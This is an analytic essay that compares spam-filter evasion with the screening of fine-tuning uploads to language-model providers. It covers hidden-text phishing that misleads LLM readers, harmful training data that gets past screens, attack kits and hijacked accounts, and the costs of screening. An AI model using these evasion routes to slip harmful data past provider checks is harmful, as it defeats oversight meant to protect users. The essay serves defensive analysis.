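Attackers still use the good-word attacks of 2004. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails since April that hid harmless text from the recipient, including words such as "puppy" and "book". Barracuda says such text now also misleads language models that read the whole message. Barracuda sells a product that it says can help, and it doesn't report how many of these emails would have passed other filters.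 But attackers probably wouldn't keep hiding text on this scale if it never worked.

Barracuda recommends comparing the hidden text with what the reader sees. Screeners can't make that comparison with fine-tuning data, because the attack can succeed without anyone reading it. The evidence so far fits the prediction, since Egler et al. and Balcells Obeso et al. both got harmful data past screens.

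A provider could refute this prediction with a screen that reads only the uploaded data. The provider would have to give outside testers a full description of the screen, a month to try to evade it, and several hundred attempts. The screen would have to catch at least 90% of attacks of each type at a false positive rate of 1%, then do so again a year later with new testers. The second test is essential because SpamAssassin's 2007 version performed best on spam its developers had already seen.

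### Crude attempts will persist beside refined ones

Old tricks made up a substantial part of spam in 2010. The easiest attacks will probably last even longer in fine-tuning, where a rejected file may cost the customer nothing. New attackers also arrive each year without knowing what earlier ones learned. If a provider removed its check for openly harmful examples because nobody had submitted any lately, it would soon see them again.

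Phishing suggests that even unskilled customers could submit refined attacks if someone sold or shared a training file that worked. Barracuda found that 90% of high-volume phishing campaigns use ready-made kits, which let unskilled criminals rent a skilled person's work. One such service, Tycoon2FA, accounted for 76% of the phishing sites that Microsoft found hidden behind CAPTCHAs in December 2025.

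Defenders can also target the kits themselves. Microsoft led an operation against Tycoon2FA in March 2026, and by June the number of phishing messages linked to it had fallen 92% from the late-2025 average. No other service had replaced it at that scale. A widely shared training file would be similarly vulnerable once a provider had identified one copy.

Almost no direct evidence exists about fine-tuning, since providers don't publish what they reject. The prediction would be wrong if a large provider that kept its basic checks reported in two consecutive years that openly harmful files made up less than 5% of confirmed attacks.

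### Defence will shift towards accounts, behaviour and cost

Researchers began studying spammers' networks because message content was easy to change. Ramachandran and Feamster, in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, traced 10 million messages over 18 months to learn which addresses sent them, how long each sender stayed active and how botnets behaved. Mail companies later combined this kind of evidence with authentication and sender reputation, and they continued to filter content. Google says 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next, so a list of known files would miss most of them.

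Attackers adapted to filters that judge the sender by sending through trusted services and accounts. In the June 2026 payroll campaign, the messages passed authentication because the sender used a properly configured domain and Amazon's email service. Kaspersky found scammers sending their text through Google Forms and OpenAI's invitations to join an organisation, so that it arrived from a trusted company's servers. Barracuda reported that 34% of companies had at least one hijacked account every month. A fine-tuning provider that trusts established customers would also be exposed to hijacked accounts.

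Blocking abuse in one place can also move it elsewhere. The phishing email that Microsoft counted declined in the second quarter of 2026, while malicious calls through Teams, its workplace chat program, rose to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) recorded 425,808 phishing attacks in June, the most in any month since April 2023. APWG, an industry group, depends partly on people forwarding suspicious mail, so its count has gaps too, but there is no sign in it that phishing as a whole was shrinking. If screening drives attackers away from one fine-tuning service, their obvious alternatives are less careful services and downloadable models.

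So far, the shift in fine-tuning is more a possibility than a trend. OpenAI limits who may submit jobs, but apparently not for security. This prediction will have failed if, at the end of 2029, the large services still ask new customers for little more than a payment method and have added no checks that link accounts or uploads.

### Access will narrow where checking costs too much

Email provides the least support for this prediction. No company can close email, and Gmail remains free although Google filters billions of messages a day. Checking one more message costs Google almost nothing, whereas auditing a small fine-tuning job and reviewing false alarms can cost more than the job earns.

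Let *r* be what the provider earns on a job before any checks, *a* the cost of an audit, *v* the cost of reviewing a flagged job and *H* the damage to the provider from releasing a harmful model. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*, the expected profit is

$$r - a - \big(bd + (1-b)f\big)\,v - b\,(1-d)\,H$$

With Egler and colleagues' rates, a $1 audit, a $60 review and one malicious job in a thousand, screening and missed attacks cost the provider about $6 per job if each harmful release costs it $10,000. A job that earns less than that loses money. If only one in ten thousand jobs from long-standing customers is malicious, the cost for those customers is about $2 per job. The provider would therefore have reason to raise its minimum price or turn away new customers with small jobs, but keep serving established businesses. The $10,000 is a guess, and a provider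 that bears little of the harm would have less reason to restrict anyone.

OpenAI closed its service, but apparently not because of the cost of screening, so the closure probably doesn't confirm the prediction. Tinker has meanwhile added models. The prediction would gain support if a provider shut out new or small customers, kept the rest and cited the cost of screening. A service that let anyone fine-tune a model close to the best available for a few dollars, audited every job and still made money would be evidence against it. Cheaper audits could make such a service possible, just as cheap filtering allowed email to stay open.
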